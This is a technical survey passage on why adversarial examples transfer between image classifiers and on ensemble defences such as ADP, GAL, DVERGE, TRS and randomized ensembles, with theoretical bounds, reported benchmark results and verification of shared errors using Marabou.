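*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) reports that, in single networks, the distance to the decision boundary (the surface where the label changes) increases smoothly but less than proportionally as a search covers more dimensions of the adversarial subspace. The first few dimensions account for most of the increase. This fits the linear picture, where the distance grows with the square root of the number of directions, but it does not show whether two networks share those directions.

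Large shared regions of error suggest that the networks' decision boundaries are close together. Tramèr and colleagues measured the distance between boundaries for a logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network, each trained on MNIST. From each test image, they moved towards an adversarial input, towards the nearest image of another class, and towards a random input of another class. The gap between two models' boundaries was usually smaller than the distance from the image to either boundary, so an attack that goes somewhat past one boundary is likely to cross the other. The gaps were much larger, however, for adversarial inputs made against the support vector machine.

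In the adversarial direction, the average distance to the network's boundary was 1.64, and the average gap between that boundary and another network's was 0.32. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacks against itself, widened the gap to 0.63. An attack then had to be about 2.27 long on average to cross both boundaries, still less than half the permitted length of 5. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports later research that revises this finding. In that research, adversarial inputs made against ordinary networks did not transfer to adversarially trained ones.

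Liu and colleagues also found aligned decision boundaries on ImageNet. For one photograph, they plotted the labels from all five networks on a plane formed by VGG-16's gradient and a random direction orthogonal to it. The regions where the networks were correct overlapped closely, and every network misclassified the image after a short move along VGG-16's gradient. The plot covers only one image, but it shows that boundaries can lie close together even when the gradients at the image are almost orthogonal.

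An attack can also target several networks directly. Liu and colleagues averaged the output probabilities of four networks and attacked the average. With a root mean square change of only about 17, they fooled all four networks on every image. A fifth network, which the attack had not used, classified at most 6% of the images correctly.

Getting several networks to choose the same wrong label is harder than getting them all to misclassify an image. When Liu and colleagues attacked one network to produce a chosen label, the others gave that label on at most 4% of images. A majority vote can still be correct if the networks' wrong labels differ, but this protection is limited. When they attacked four networks together, the fifth network chose the attacker's label on 11% to 46% of images.

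### Bounds on transfer from gradients and curvature

Curvature can explain why networks with orthogonal gradients share errors. In another illustration, suppose each of two members has margin 1 − gᵢ·δ − ‖δ‖² after a perturbation δ, where ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of δ and the members' gradients at the original image are orthogonal and of length 1. Fooling one member takes a perturbation of length at least 0.62, and fooling both takes at least 0.71, which is 1.14 times as long. At the point where both fail, the cosine of the angle between their gradients has risen from 0 to 0.8. Measuring the gradients only at the original image would greatly overstate the diversity an attacker faces.

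Adversarial perturbations may transfer between two networks even if their gradients are orthogonal almost everywhere. For example, the networks' decision boundaries could be fine staircases that stay close together, with one running horizontally wherever the other runs vertically. A step across one boundary would then almost always cross the other. *TRS* (2021) uses a similar picture to argue that limiting transfer requires smoothness as well as different gradients.

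The paper gives an upper and a lower bound on the probability of transfer from a network F to a network G. Transfer here means that both networks label an ordinary image correctly, and both mislabel the altered version that an attack produces against F. The perturbation has Euclidean length at most ε, and the bounds use these quantities:

- η_F and η_G are the networks' error rates on ordinary images.
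- ξ_F and ξ_G are their average losses on ordinary images.
- S_max and S_min are the largest and smallest cosines of the angle between the two loss gradients, over all inputs and labels.
- β measures smoothness: moving an input by a distance t changes either network's loss gradient by at most βt. A small β means a gently curved loss.
- B is an upper limit on the length of either loss gradient, for any input and label.
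- ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either network gives to a wrong label on any ordinary image.

The upper bound is

P(transfer) ≤ (ξ_F + ξ_G) / (ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S_max)/2)) − βε²),

and it holds only when the denominator is positive. The square root is cos(θ/2) from the linear illustration, written in terms of cos θ. The proof uses it in the same way: no perturbation can align closely with both gradients if they point in different directions, so at least one network's loss rises relatively little. For the attack to fool that network anyway, its loss on the original image must already have been high. Since the average loss is low, this can't happen often.

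Suppose both average losses are 0.1, ℓ_min = 4, εB = 1.9 and βε² = 0.1. With orthogonal gradients (S_max = 0), the bound is about 30%. With S_max = 0.5 it is 56%, and with S_max = 1 it exceeds 100% and gives no information. Curvature has just as strong an effect. With orthogonal gradients, raising βε² to 0.5 increases the bound from 30% to 78%. When βε² reaches 0.8, the denominator is negative and the theorem no longer applies.

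The bound also depends heavily on how robust each network is. In the same example, the limit on gradient length alone implies that an attack can fool either network on at most 50% of images. The condition on ℓ_min is also hard to meet, because it covers every ordinary image. With ten labels and the usual logarithmic loss, a single misclassified image makes ℓ_min at most 2.3, since the network gives its chosen label a probability of at least 10%.

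The lower bound needs three more quantities. Let a be an upper limit on the attack's failure rate against F. The other two, d_F and d_G, describe roughly how far a perturbation must reach along each network's gradient to fool it. To calculate them, take the lowest loss that the network gives to any wrong label on the altered image. Subtract the correct label's loss on the original image, and divide by the length of the gradient there. For d_F, subtract βε²/2 before dividing and take the minimum over all images; for d_G, add βε²/2 and take the maximum. The bound is then

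P(transfer) ≥ (1 − a) − (η_F + η_G) − [ε(1 + a) − d_F(1 − a)] / (ε − d_G) − [ε(1 − a) / (ε − d_G)] √(2 − 2S_min),

with d_G below ε. The last term disappears when the gradients always point the same way, and grows as they diverge. The guaranteed rate of transfer therefore rises with gradient similarity, provided the other quantities stay the same.

However, this lower bound can be far below the true transfer rate. If F and G are the same network, every successful attack transfers, but the guaranteed rate is never above zero. This is because d_F is a minimum and d_G a maximum, so d_F is then at most d_G. The formula gives a positive guarantee only if G is consistently easier to fool than F.

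Both bounds assume a finite β, which ReLU networks generally lack because their gradients jump wherever a node switches between active and inactive, however small the step. For these networks, the theorems indicate which properties to control but do not guarantee a rate of transfer.

An experiment in *TRS* supports the argument about smoothness. An MNIST ensemble trained only for low gradient similarity scored 0.0% under a 50-step gradient attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.1. When the training also encouraged smoothness, the ensemble scored 93.0%.

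### Shared features

The geometry doesn't explain why separately trained networks end up with similar boundaries. Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the cause is the data. According to *DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), Ilyas and colleagues distinguished robust features, which people recognise and small changes barely affect, from non-robust features, which predict the label well on ordinary images but which a small perturbation can reverse. Training rewards accuracy, and therefore favours the use of non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues found in experiments that networks trained independently on the same data tend to learn similar ones.

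Yang and colleagues turned this idea into a test for two networks. They take two unrelated images, such as a ship and a dog, and alter the ship slightly until a hidden layer of the first network responds to it much as it does to the dog. The result still looks like a ship, but the first network should label it "dog". They then measure the second network's loss for the label "dog" on the same image. A low loss means the second network has also responded to changes a person would hardly notice. In ensembles of three networks trained normally on CIFAR-10, they found members that were vulnerable to perturbations in the same direction.

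A controlled experiment by Tramèr and colleagues shows that transfer can disappear when models rely on different features. They trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell 3s from 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and over 60% of adversarial inputs transferred between them. They then added a pattern to every image by giving two central pixels opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. A linear model can't use this pattern because neither pixel is informative on its own, but a quadratic model can multiply the two values and identify the digit from the sign of the product.

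Both models trained on the altered images remained easy to fool. An ordinary gradient attack fooled the linear model, and changing the signs of the central pixels fooled the quadratic one. Neither perturbation transferred to the other model, but combining the two fooled both models at once, so they still had mutual errors.

### Findings from 2025 and 2026

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) supports the view that shared features cause transfer, and adds a possible mechanism inside the network. It studies networks in superposition, which represent more features than they have dimensions. The features can't all be orthogonal, so they interfere. For example, if a network stores three features as directions 120° apart in a plane, activating one by 1 changes the reading of each of the others by −0.5. An attacker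 can therefore suppress one feature by activating others.

Stevinson and colleagues found that superposition was enough to make a network vulnerable in synthetic settings where they controlled how much of it occurred. Models trained on similar data developed similar patterns of interference, which would explain why attacks transfer between them. The researchers present this as a complement to the earlier explanations. Their experiments do not establish how much of the transfer between ordinary image classifiers is due to superposition.

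Robust features, as well as fragile ones, can help attacks transfer between networks if several networks depend on them. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that adversarial inputs made against adversarially trained networks transferred better than those made against ordinary networks. It also examined which parts of an image influenced each network's decision, and found that adversarially trained networks relied more on meaningful regions. Attacks on such general features also affect other networks that use them.

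Evidence is mixed on whether attacks transfer better between networks with similar architectures. Liu and colleagues found that attacks on one ResNet did not necessarily transfer better to another ResNet than attacks on VGG-16 did. *Defense That Attacks* reports that attacks transfer well between some closely related networks, such as two sizes of DenseNet, even without adversarial training, and attributes this to the networks' similar features.

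*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) studies classifiers that identify manipulated images of people. It finds that transfer depends strongly on the pair of networks and is strongly associated with shared pretraining (earlier training on other data). This is consistent with the finding that further training on a common teacher's labels made a pool of MNIST classifiers easier to fool with few inputs. Shared architecture mattered more for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another. The study did not measure gradients or internal features directly, so its results can't show which of the proposed mechanisms was responsible.

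These explanations also do not make individual cases predictable. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites 2021 work by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular adversarial input would fool a network the attacker had not seen. If all of an ensemble's members are available, their owner can test each pair directly.

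## Training members to have different weaknesses

Besides testing finished members for shared errors, an ensemble's owner can try to prevent such errors during training. Ordinary training minimises each member's cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that it gives the correct label. This is about 0.1 when the probability is 90% and 2.3 when it is 10%. Training for diversity usually minimises a sum such as

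average cross-entropy + λ × similarity of the members,

where λ sets how much accuracy the training may sacrifice for diversity.

A term like this can make an ensemble more robust by making its members vulnerable to different perturbations or by making each member harder to fool on its own. The ensemble's accuracy under attack doesn't distinguish between these effects, so it is also important to test attacks on single members.

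### ADP: different scores for the wrong labels

In 2019, Pang and colleagues proposed adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), which trains members to predict the correct label but to divide the remaining probability among the wrong labels differently from one another. Suppose an attack lowers the probability of the correct label, "0", to 0.4 in each of three members. If all three give the remaining 0.6 to "6", the average favours "6". If one gives it to "6", one to "8" and one to "9", each of those labels averages 0.2, so the average still favours "0" even though every member is wrong.

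For K members, ADP minimises

CE₁ + … + CE_K − α H(p̄) − β log det(MᵀM),

where CEₖ is the cross-entropy of member k, and α and β are weights. H(p̄) is the entropy of the members' average probabilities, which is larger when the probability is spread over more labels. M has one column per member, holding that member's probabilities for the wrong labels, rescaled to Euclidean length 1. The determinant measures how far apart the columns point.

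For two members, the determinant is 1 − cos²φ, where φ is the angle between their columns. If one member divides its wrong-label probability between "6" and "8" in the ratio 3 to 4, and the other in the ratio 4 to 3, the cosine is 0.96 and the determinant is 0.08. If the first instead puts all its wrong-label probability on "6" and the second puts all of its on "8", the determinant reaches its maximum of 1. The entropy term keeps some probability on the wrong labels. Without it, training could push the correct label's probability so close to 1 that differences among the other labels would hardly affect the average.

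ADP compares members' outputs on the training images but does not control how those outputs change when an attacker alters an image. Two members can rank the wrong labels differently and still have almost the same decision boundary. When Yang and colleagues attacked single members of an ADP ensemble trained on CIFAR-10, 60% to 70% of the adversarial inputs also fooled another member.

### GAL: misaligned gradients

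The gradient alignment loss (GAL) addresses the response to perturbations directly. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, started from the largest cosine between the loss gradients of any two members. Because a maximum is awkward to minimise by gradient descent, they replaced it with a smooth approximation:

GAL = log Σ exp(cos θₐᵦ), summed over all pairs of members a and b.

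Here θₐᵦ is the angle between the two members' loss gradients with respect to the image. Training minimises the average cross-entropy plus λ times GAL, with λ = 0.5 in their experiments.

The approximation is loose. Five members form ten pairs, so GAL is log 10 ≈ 2.30 when all the gradients are orthogonal. If the gradients of one pair become identical and the rest stay orthogonal, the largest cosine rises from 0 to 1, but GAL rises only to 2.46. A single pair with a shared weakness therefore adds little to the penalty.

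Inactive nodes in a ReLU network have a slope of zero, which leaves many zeros in the loss gradient and provides little signal for training. Kariyappa and Qureshi therefore replaced ReLU with a "leaky" version that multiplies negative inputs by a small factor instead of setting them to zero. They also added random noise to some training images so that the gradients would diverge around each image as well as at it.

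They tested GAL only against transferred attacks, made on a separately trained five-member ensemble with the same architecture as the target. For ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1 and changes of up to 0.03, the most effective of five attacks left an ordinary ensemble with 8.6% accuracy and the GAL ensemble with 50.0%. GAL lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 88.9% to 84.0%. With changes of up to 0.09, the GAL ensemble had only 11.7% accuracy.

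Training the members on adversarial inputs made against a fixed network, without a diversity term, did better. This method reached 65.9% accuracy under the strongest attack at a perturbation size of 0.03, and 87.9% on unaltered images. Adding GAL raised accuracy under attack to 71.3% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 84.7%. Misaligned gradients therefore helped, but most of the combined gain came from training on transferred attacks.

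### DVERGE: separate fragile features

DVERGE builds on the ship-and-dog test described earlier. If a member's hidden layer represents a slightly altered ship as a dog, the altered picture reveals the fragile features that member uses to recognise dogs. The method trains the other members to keep labelling the picture "ship".

More precisely, the training draws a target image x and an unrelated source image x_s with correct label y_s. For each member j it searches the perturbation ball around x_s for the image x′ⱼ to which a chosen hidden layer of member j responds most nearly as it does to x. Each member i then minimises

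Σ CEᵢ(x′ⱼ, y_s), summed over all other members j,

averaged over random pairs of images. With three members, each altered ship made from the first member becomes a training image for the second and third. All members take turns, so that each keeps moving away from the current weaknesses of the others.

Yang and colleagues first considered rewarding a member for a high loss on the label "dog". But that loss has no upper limit, so training could keep raising it indefinitely, to the detriment of everything else. They instead trained the member to answer "ship", which gives training a definite goal. They also dropped the usual loss on unaltered images, because an altered ship is so close to the original that a member that learns to classify one largely learns to classify the other.

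DVERGE resembles adversarial training, except that each member learns from attacks on the other members instead of attacks on itself. A member can satisfy the objective by relying on fragile features that the others do not use. Because members do not have to avoid fragile features altogether, DVERGE loses less accuracy on unaltered images than adversarial training does.

In a three-member DVERGE ensemble on CIFAR-10, only 3% to 6% of the adversarial inputs that fooled one member also fooled another. In a three-member GAL ensemble, more than 80% of the inputs that fooled one member of a particular pair also fooled the other, which suggests that GAL training had left those two members largely alike.

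### The comparison on CIFAR-10

Yang and colleagues compared the methods on ensembles of three, five and eight ResNet-20 networks that average their probabilities. The white-box attack took 50 gradient steps from each of five random starting points. For the transferred attacks, they trained separate ordinary ensembles and made 30 adversarial versions of every test image against them. An image counted as correct only if the ensemble being tested labeled all 30 versions correctly. In the table, ε is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, and 0.03 is about 8 levels on the 0-to-255 scale. Each cell gives the accuracy with three, five and eight members, averaged over three training runs.

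| Training | Unaltered images | Transferred, ε = 0.03 | White-box, ε = 0.01 | White-box, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9 / 93.9 / 94.4% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 1.1 / 1.8 / 2.8% | 0 / 0 / 0% |
| ADP | 92.8 / 93.2 / 93.4% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 9.3 / 11.2 / 12.7% | 0 / 0.1 / 2.5% |
| GAL | 88.3 / 91.1 / 92.4% | 39.8 / 33.3 / 21.7% | 9.3 / 32.2 / 38.8% | 0 / 0.5 / 0.9% |
| DVERGE | 91.3 / 91.9 / 91.1% | 51.0 / 55.0 / 65.0% | 37.4 / 47.7 / 56.5% | 2.2 / 5.2 / 10.7% |
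| Adversarial training | 77.2 / 78.6 / 79.4% | 73.2 / 73.8 / 74.9% | 69.1 / 69.6 / 70.9% | 48.2 / 48.5 / 48.9% |
| DVERGE with adversarial training | 81.4 / 83.4 / 85.0% | 75.3 / 76.6 / 76.8% | 71.4 / 73.2 / 72.3% | 44.1 / 42.2 / 40.8% |

DVERGE protects much better against transferred attacks than against white-box ones. With eight members and ε = 0.03, its accuracy is 65.0% under transferred attacks and 10.7% under white-box attacks. The 65.0% applies only when the attacker doesn't know the training method. When Yang and colleagues generated the transferred attacks on other DVERGE ensembles, accuracy fell to 32.0%. In the corresponding test of GAL with three members, accuracy fell from 39.8% to 13.8%.

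The ensembles can also be compared by the size of the white-box perturbation that reduces their accuracy to roughly 10%. This is about 0.01 for three members trained with ADP or GAL, about 0.02 for three trained with DVERGE, about 0.03 for eight trained with DVERGE, and about 0.07 for three trained adversarially. DVERGE therefore improves robustness to white-box attacks, and adding members improves it further, but the increase in the perturbation an attacker needs is limited, much as it is with orthogonal gradients in the linear example.

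Increasing adversarially trained ensembles from three members to eight raised their white-box accuracy at ε = 0.03 by only 0.7 percentage points. Nearly all their robustness must therefore come from how robust each member is on its own.

Compared with adversarial training alone, combining the two methods raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points on unaltered images and slightly against transferred attacks, but lowered it by 4 to 8 points under the white-box attack at ε = 0.03. Yang and colleagues attribute the trade-off to limited capacity, since a network that learns more fragile features has less room for robust ones. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the combined method used attacks on each member, while adversarial training alone used attacks on the whole ensemble.

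The gains also took more training time. Three members took 1 hour to train with the ordinary method, 2 with ADP, 7.5 with GAL, 10.5 with DVERGE and 11.5 with adversarial training.

### Where DVERGE's gain comes from

DVERGE picks the hidden layer at random in each pass through the data. To examine this choice, Yang and colleagues also trained three-member ensembles with one fixed layer each. Attacks transferred least between members when the fixed layer was near the output. Yang and colleagues were surprised to find that members trained with a layer near the input better withstood attacks aimed directly at them.

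Ensembles whose members were individually more robust were also more robust overall. The ensemble that used the seventh of 20 layers reached 50.7% accuracy under transferred attacks at ε = 0.03 and 39.3% under white-box attacks at ε = 0.01, compared with 37.3% and 33.5% for the one that used the output layer. Some of DVERGE's advantage therefore comes from making each member harder to fool, although its objective is based only on the other members' weaknesses.

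Using larger perturbations in training makes the altered ship resemble the dog more closely inside the network, which pushes the members to differ more. When Yang and colleagues raised the limit on perturbation size from 0.05 to 0.07 for five members, accuracy under transferred attacks rose from 57.2% to 66.5%, but white-box accuracy at ε = 0.01 fell from 48.9% to 42.3%. Most pairs of members had become more different, but 79% of the adversarial inputs made against the second member now fooled the fourth, and 48% of those made against the fourth fooled the second. An average over all pairs could easily hide a pair like this one. Yang and colleagues suspect that such pairs caused the loss of white-box robustness.

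### TRS: dissimilar gradients and smoothness

TRS follows from the bounds on transfer in the previous section, which depend on both the angle between gradients and the curvature of the loss. For every pair of members F and G, its training adds

λₐ |cos θ| + λ_b max (‖∇ℓ_F‖ + ‖∇ℓ_G‖).

Here θ is the angle between the two loss gradients at the training image, ‖∇ℓ_F‖ is the length of F's loss gradient, and the maximum is taken over a small perturbation ball around the image. Training averages this penalty over all pairs and adds it to the average cross-entropy.

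Unlike GAL, the first part uses the absolute value of the cosine. GAL is lowest when gradients point as far apart as possible, which for two members means in opposite directions. A change to the input that makes one member more confident in the correct label then makes the other less confident. *TRS* argues that such members contradict each other instead of being usefully diverse, so its penalty is lowest when the gradients are orthogonal.

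The second part is a proxy for smoothness, which is hard to control directly. Shorter gradients tend to go with smaller weights, which limit how quickly the network's behaviour changes. Searching the ball for the point with the longest gradients prevents training from flattening the loss only at the image itself.

The table extends the MNIST comparison in the previous section. It gives accuracy under a 50-step white-box attack for TRS, the three earlier methods and two reduced versions of TRS. The first reduced version penalises only the gradient angle. The second also penalises gradient length, but only at the image itself, without searching the ball around it.

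| Training | MNIST, ε = 0.1 | MNIST, ε = 0.15 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.01 | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 4.5% | 1.0% | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| GAL | 4.1% | 0.6% | 8.3% | 0.6% |
| DVERGE | 69.2% | 28.8% | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| Gradient angle only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient angle, and gradient length at the image | 73.4% | 30.2% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| TRS | 93.0% | 85.1% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

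The part that controls gradient length does not compare members. It adds one quantity for F to one for G, so it could equally be applied to a single network. Since controlling the gradient angle alone gives no measurable robustness here, much of the improvement probably comes from making each member more robust. *TRS* reports that both parts matter and that smoothness contributes slightly more.

The DVERGE figures for CIFAR-10 closely match the 37.4% and 10.2% that Yang and colleagues obtained with three members, so the two experiments can be roughly compared. Their adversarially trained ensemble of three reached 69.1% at ε = 0.01 and 59.2% at ε = 0.02, well above TRS, but it was much less accurate on unaltered images than the diversity methods.

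### Lipschitz constants and LOTOS

Making members smoother may also make them more alike. Moving an input by a distance t changes a network's scores by at most Lt, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. *LOTOS*, a 2024 paper on training robust ensembles, found that lowering this constant makes each member more robust but also makes adversarial inputs transfer between members more often.

A simple bound makes this plausible. If two networks' margins on an image differ by d, and each margin changes by at most Lt within a distance t of the image, then the margins differ by at most d + 2Lt anywhere within that distance. A smaller L lowers this limit on how far apart the margins can be.

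However, a higher transfer rate does not always mean more mutual errors. Suppose an attack causes errors in the first member on 80% of images, and half of these inputs transfer, so the attack causes mutual errors on 40% of images. If smoother training reduces the first member's error rate under attack to 30% but raises the transfer rate to 70%, mutual errors fall to 21%. The ensemble has improved, though it would have improved more if the transfer rate had stayed at 50%.

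*LOTOS* is meant to keep the benefit of a low Lipschitz constant without the extra transfer. It penalises overlap between the input directions that corresponding linear layers of two members amplify most, so that a perturbation with a large effect on one member's layer has a smaller effect on the other's.

### Stronger tests of the same defences

Weak attacks made several of these methods look more robust than they were. In the *TRS* experiments on CIFAR-10, an attack with a single gradient step at ε = 0.02 left ADP with 58.8% accuracy, while 50 smaller steps left it with 0.1%. The figures were 63.8% and 10.5% for DVERGE, and 44.2% and 15.1% for TRS. TRS was therefore the least accurate of the three under the one-step attack and the most accurate under the 50-step attack.

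More attack steps do not always solve the problem. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, the eight-member ADP ensemble had 4.9% accuracy under the white-box attack at ε = 0.02 but only 0.4% under transferred attacks. A white-box attacker could have used the same transferred inputs, so the white-box attack must have missed some errors. Yang and colleagues suggest that ADP obscures the gradients, so the attack can no longer follow them to adversarial inputs.

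In 2020, a team led by Florian Tramèr circumvented thirteen published defences with attacks designed for each one. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) lists ADP among the ensemble defences that this work broke.

*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) tested nine defences, including ADP, against attackers who don't know the weights but can submit images to the defended classifier. Such an attacker relabels some training data with the classifier's predictions, trains a substitute network on that data, and attacks the substitute. The substitute behaves more like the defended classifier than an ordinary network would. Obscured gradients offer little protection here, because the attacker computes gradients on the substitute. Seven of the nine defences improved security by less than 25% compared with an undefended network.

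### Randomized ensembles

For each input, a randomized ensemble picks one member at random, with fixed probabilities, and returns that member's label instead of combining the outputs of all members. The attacker knows the members and the probabilities but not which member will be picked. Only one network runs per input, so the method needs no more computation than a single network.

In 2020, Pinot and colleagues proposed building such ensembles by adversarially training one network, then training a second on adversarial inputs made against the first. In their tests, the ensemble did much better than the first network alone against an attack that followed the gradient of the members' average loss.

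Dbouk and Shanbhag showed why this attack can fail. Suppose two linear members have the same margin m and orthogonal gradients, and the attacker can perturb the input by a Euclidean length of 1.2m. Following one member's gradient fools that member, so the randomized ensemble errs half the time. Following the average gradient lowers both margins by only 0.85m and fools neither. If the two gradients are exactly opposite and equally long, they cancel out and the attack leaves the input unchanged. Training for dissimilar gradients can therefore raise the ensemble's measured robustness simply by making this attack less effective.

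Their own attack, ARC, goes through the members one at a time. It adjusts the perturbation to try to fool each member and keeps the change only if the ensemble's expected accuracy does not rise. They proved that for linear members with two labels, ARC finds an adversarial perturbation whenever one exists and every member classifies the original image correctly. For deep networks, ARC relies on local linear approximations, and the guarantee no longer holds.

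They tested ensembles of two networks trained with Pinot and colleagues' method. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Dataset and ε | Ensemble, average-loss attack | Ensemble, ARC | First network alone, gradient attack | First network alone, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, 8/255 | 66.0% | 52.0% | 53.6% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 61.1% | 40.7% | 45.7% | 42.4% |
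| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 33.4% | 17.5% | 22.3% | 18.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 35.9% | 19.5% | 24.3% | 21.0% |

Dbouk and Shanbhag conclude that these ensembles are more vulnerable than the first network on its own. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble is 5 points worse if the single network is tested with the usual gradient attack, but less than 2 points worse if both are tested with ARC. On SVHN, the ensemble is 3 points better under ARC, but the apparent gains of 11 to 15 points under the average-loss attack largely disappear. The second network is not robust by itself, since attacks on it alone reduce its accuracy to zero on all four datasets.

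Dbouk and Shanbhag built a randomized ensemble from eight networks that they had adversarially trained independently from different random starting weights. Each network had a robust accuracy of about 62% on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of Euclidean length up to about 0.5. With these robust members, ARC was again the stronger attack, but by a relatively small margin. Using all eight improved robustness by less than 3 percentage points, and Dbouk and Shanbhag recommend this simple ensemble as a baseline for future methods.

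They also built a randomized ensemble from three DVERGE networks, each chosen with equal probability. Each network correctly classified about 87% of the adversarial inputs made against another network, but none of those made against itself. At ε = 8/255, the ensemble's accuracy was 43.4% under the average-loss attack, close to that of a single adversarially trained network, but 14.9% under ARC.

The expected accuracy of 14.9% also gives a lower bound on mutual errors. It means that, on average, 2.55 of the three networks misclassified the point that ARC found. If no point had fooled more than two networks, the average could not have exceeded 2. All three must therefore have misclassified the same point for at least 55% of the test images, including any that they got wrong without an attack.

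These networks seemed to share few errors when tested on inputs made to fool one network at a time. Such an attack stops at the first error it finds in its target, and the other networks may classify that input correctly even if their error regions overlap with the target's elsewhere in the perturbation ball. Finding an error shared by two networks requires a search that targets both at once.

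## Asking a verifier whether two networks share an error

A verifier can search a whole perturbation ball for a point that two networks both misclassify. Unlike an attack, it can also prove that no such point exists. Amir and colleagues do this without a new algorithm by joining the two networks into one larger network and running an ordinary verification query on it.

### Building the query

Their MNIST classifiers are small, with 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 30 ReLU nodes and ten outputs. To check two of them for a mutual error around an image x₀ with correct label c, the method takes four steps:

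1. Feed the same 784 pixel values to both networks. Nothing connects the two, so each computes exactly what it would compute alone. Together they have 60 hidden nodes.
2. Put the ten scores of the second network after the ten scores of the first, which gives the combined network 20 outputs.
3. Restrict the input to the perturbation ball, so that every pixel of x lies within ε of the same pixel of x₀. This is the input condition P.
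4. Require both networks to rank some wrong label at least as high as the correct one. This is the output condition Q.

If s₁ and s₂ are the two networks' scores, Q is

Two networks share an error if the same perturbed input x makes both of them misclassify. Let s₁(x, j) and s₂(x, j) be the scores the two networks give label j, and let c be the correct label. The verifier searches the allowed perturbations for an x that satisfies ( ⋁ s₁(x, j) ≥ s₁(x, c) ) ∧ ( ⋁ s₂(x, k) ≥ s₂(x, c) ), where j and k range over all labels other than c. Since j and k can differ, the networks don't have to predict the same wrong label, and a tie with the correct label counts as an error.

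The sign ⋁ means that at least one of the inequalities holds, and ∧ means "and". Q requires both networks' margins to be zero or negative at the same x. The wrong labels j and k may differ, so the networks have a mutual error if one classifies an altered "9" as a "2" and the other as a "7".

UNSAT means that at every point in the ball, at least one of the two networks is right, though not necessarily the same one everywhere. Separate queries for each network couldn't establish this, because they might return different images.

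If either network classifies every point in the ball correctly, the pair query must be UNSAT. Smaller single-network queries can therefore settle some pair queries in advance. For a pool of ten networks, this means running ten single-network queries per ball before any of the 45 pair queries.

### The runner-up shortcut

With ten labels, Q allows nine wrong labels for each network, or 81 combinations. Amir and colleagues shortened the query by testing only the runner-up, the label with the second-highest score on the unaltered image. If r₁ and r₂ are the two networks' runners-up, the condition becomes

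s₁(x, r₁) ≥ s₁(x, c) and s₂(x, r₂) ≥ s₂(x, c).

A SAT result still proves a shared error, because a network is wrong wherever its runner-up overtakes the correct label, even if a third label wins. But an UNSAT result no longer rules out a shared error. Suppose a network scores an unaltered "0" at 5 for "0", 3 for "6" and 2 for "8". If "8" overtakes "0" somewhere in the ball but "6" never does, the shortened query misses the error, even if the second network is wrong at the same point.

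This shortcut can therefore undercount mutual errors. Amir and colleagues describe it as common practice, say they used it only to speed up their experiments, and note that the full condition could also be encoded.

### A case small enough to solve by hand

Take an input with two numbers, x₁ and x₂, a ball of radius 1 around (0, 0), and three networks with these margins:

- A: 0.5 − ReLU(−x₁)
- B: 0.5 − ReLU(x₁)
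- C: 0.5 − ReLU(−x₂)

All three networks classify the centre correctly, each with a margin of 0.5. Each can be fooled individually. A is wrong when x₁ ≤ −0.5, B when x₁ ≥ 0.5, and C when x₂ ≤ −0.5.

To check A and B together, a verifier can split the query into cases by whether each network's ReLU node is active. A's node is active only when x₁ ≤ 0, and B's only when x₁ ≥ 0. A network whose node is inactive has a margin of 0.5 and classifies the input correctly. Both nodes are active only at x₁ = 0, where both margins are also 0.5. No case contains a mutual error, so the query is UNSAT.

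For A and C, the case with both nodes active covers x₁ ≤ 0 and x₂ ≤ 0, where the margins are 0.5 + x₁ and 0.5 + x₂. At (−1, −1) both margins equal −0.5, so the query is SAT.

Joining two networks in one query doesn't by itself make a verifier analyze them jointly. An incomplete verifier that bounds each margin separately would find that A's margin and B's margin can each fall to −0.5, but its bounds would not show that these minima occur at opposite ends of the ball.

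### Encoding the whole ensemble as one network

The same construction can cover an entire ensemble. Amir and colleagues place all k members side by side and add a final layer that averages their scores for each label. The average is a weighted sum with every weight equal to 1/k, so the result is a single network that a verifier can check with a standard robustness query.

Many verifiers work with linear arithmetic, but the softmax at the end of a classifier is not linear. A pair query can omit the softmax without changing either network's label, but omitting it from an ensemble that averages its members' outputs can change the ensemble's label.

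The main obstacle is computing time. Two of the MNIST networks together have about 10¹⁸ combinations of node states, while five have about 10⁴⁵. When Amir and colleagues ran the verifier Marabou on pairs of networks, queries typically took a few seconds, and roughly 1% timed out after two hours. On five-network MNIST ensembles, 35% of queries timed out after 24 hours. Those timeouts leave a range 35 percentage points wide for the ensemble's robust accuracy.

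The two rates are not strictly comparable. The pair queries used images of "0" that all ten networks labeled correctly, whereas the ensemble queries used random test images, some of them probably harder, but were allowed to run twelve times as long.

Timeouts also depended on the size of the ball. For the ten pairs in one MNIST ensemble, no query timed out at ε = 0.01, but about 5% did at ε = 0.05. Safety tends to be easy to prove in very small balls, and an error is easy to find in very large ones.

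Pair queries have another advantage when the ensemble's members have not yet been chosen. Ten networks allow 252 different ensembles of five, and verifying each ensemble directly takes a separate query for every ball. The same 45 pair queries per ball can be reused for all 252, although they test only whether two networks share an error, which is a narrower question than whether the ensemble can be fooled.

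### Joint certification in 2020

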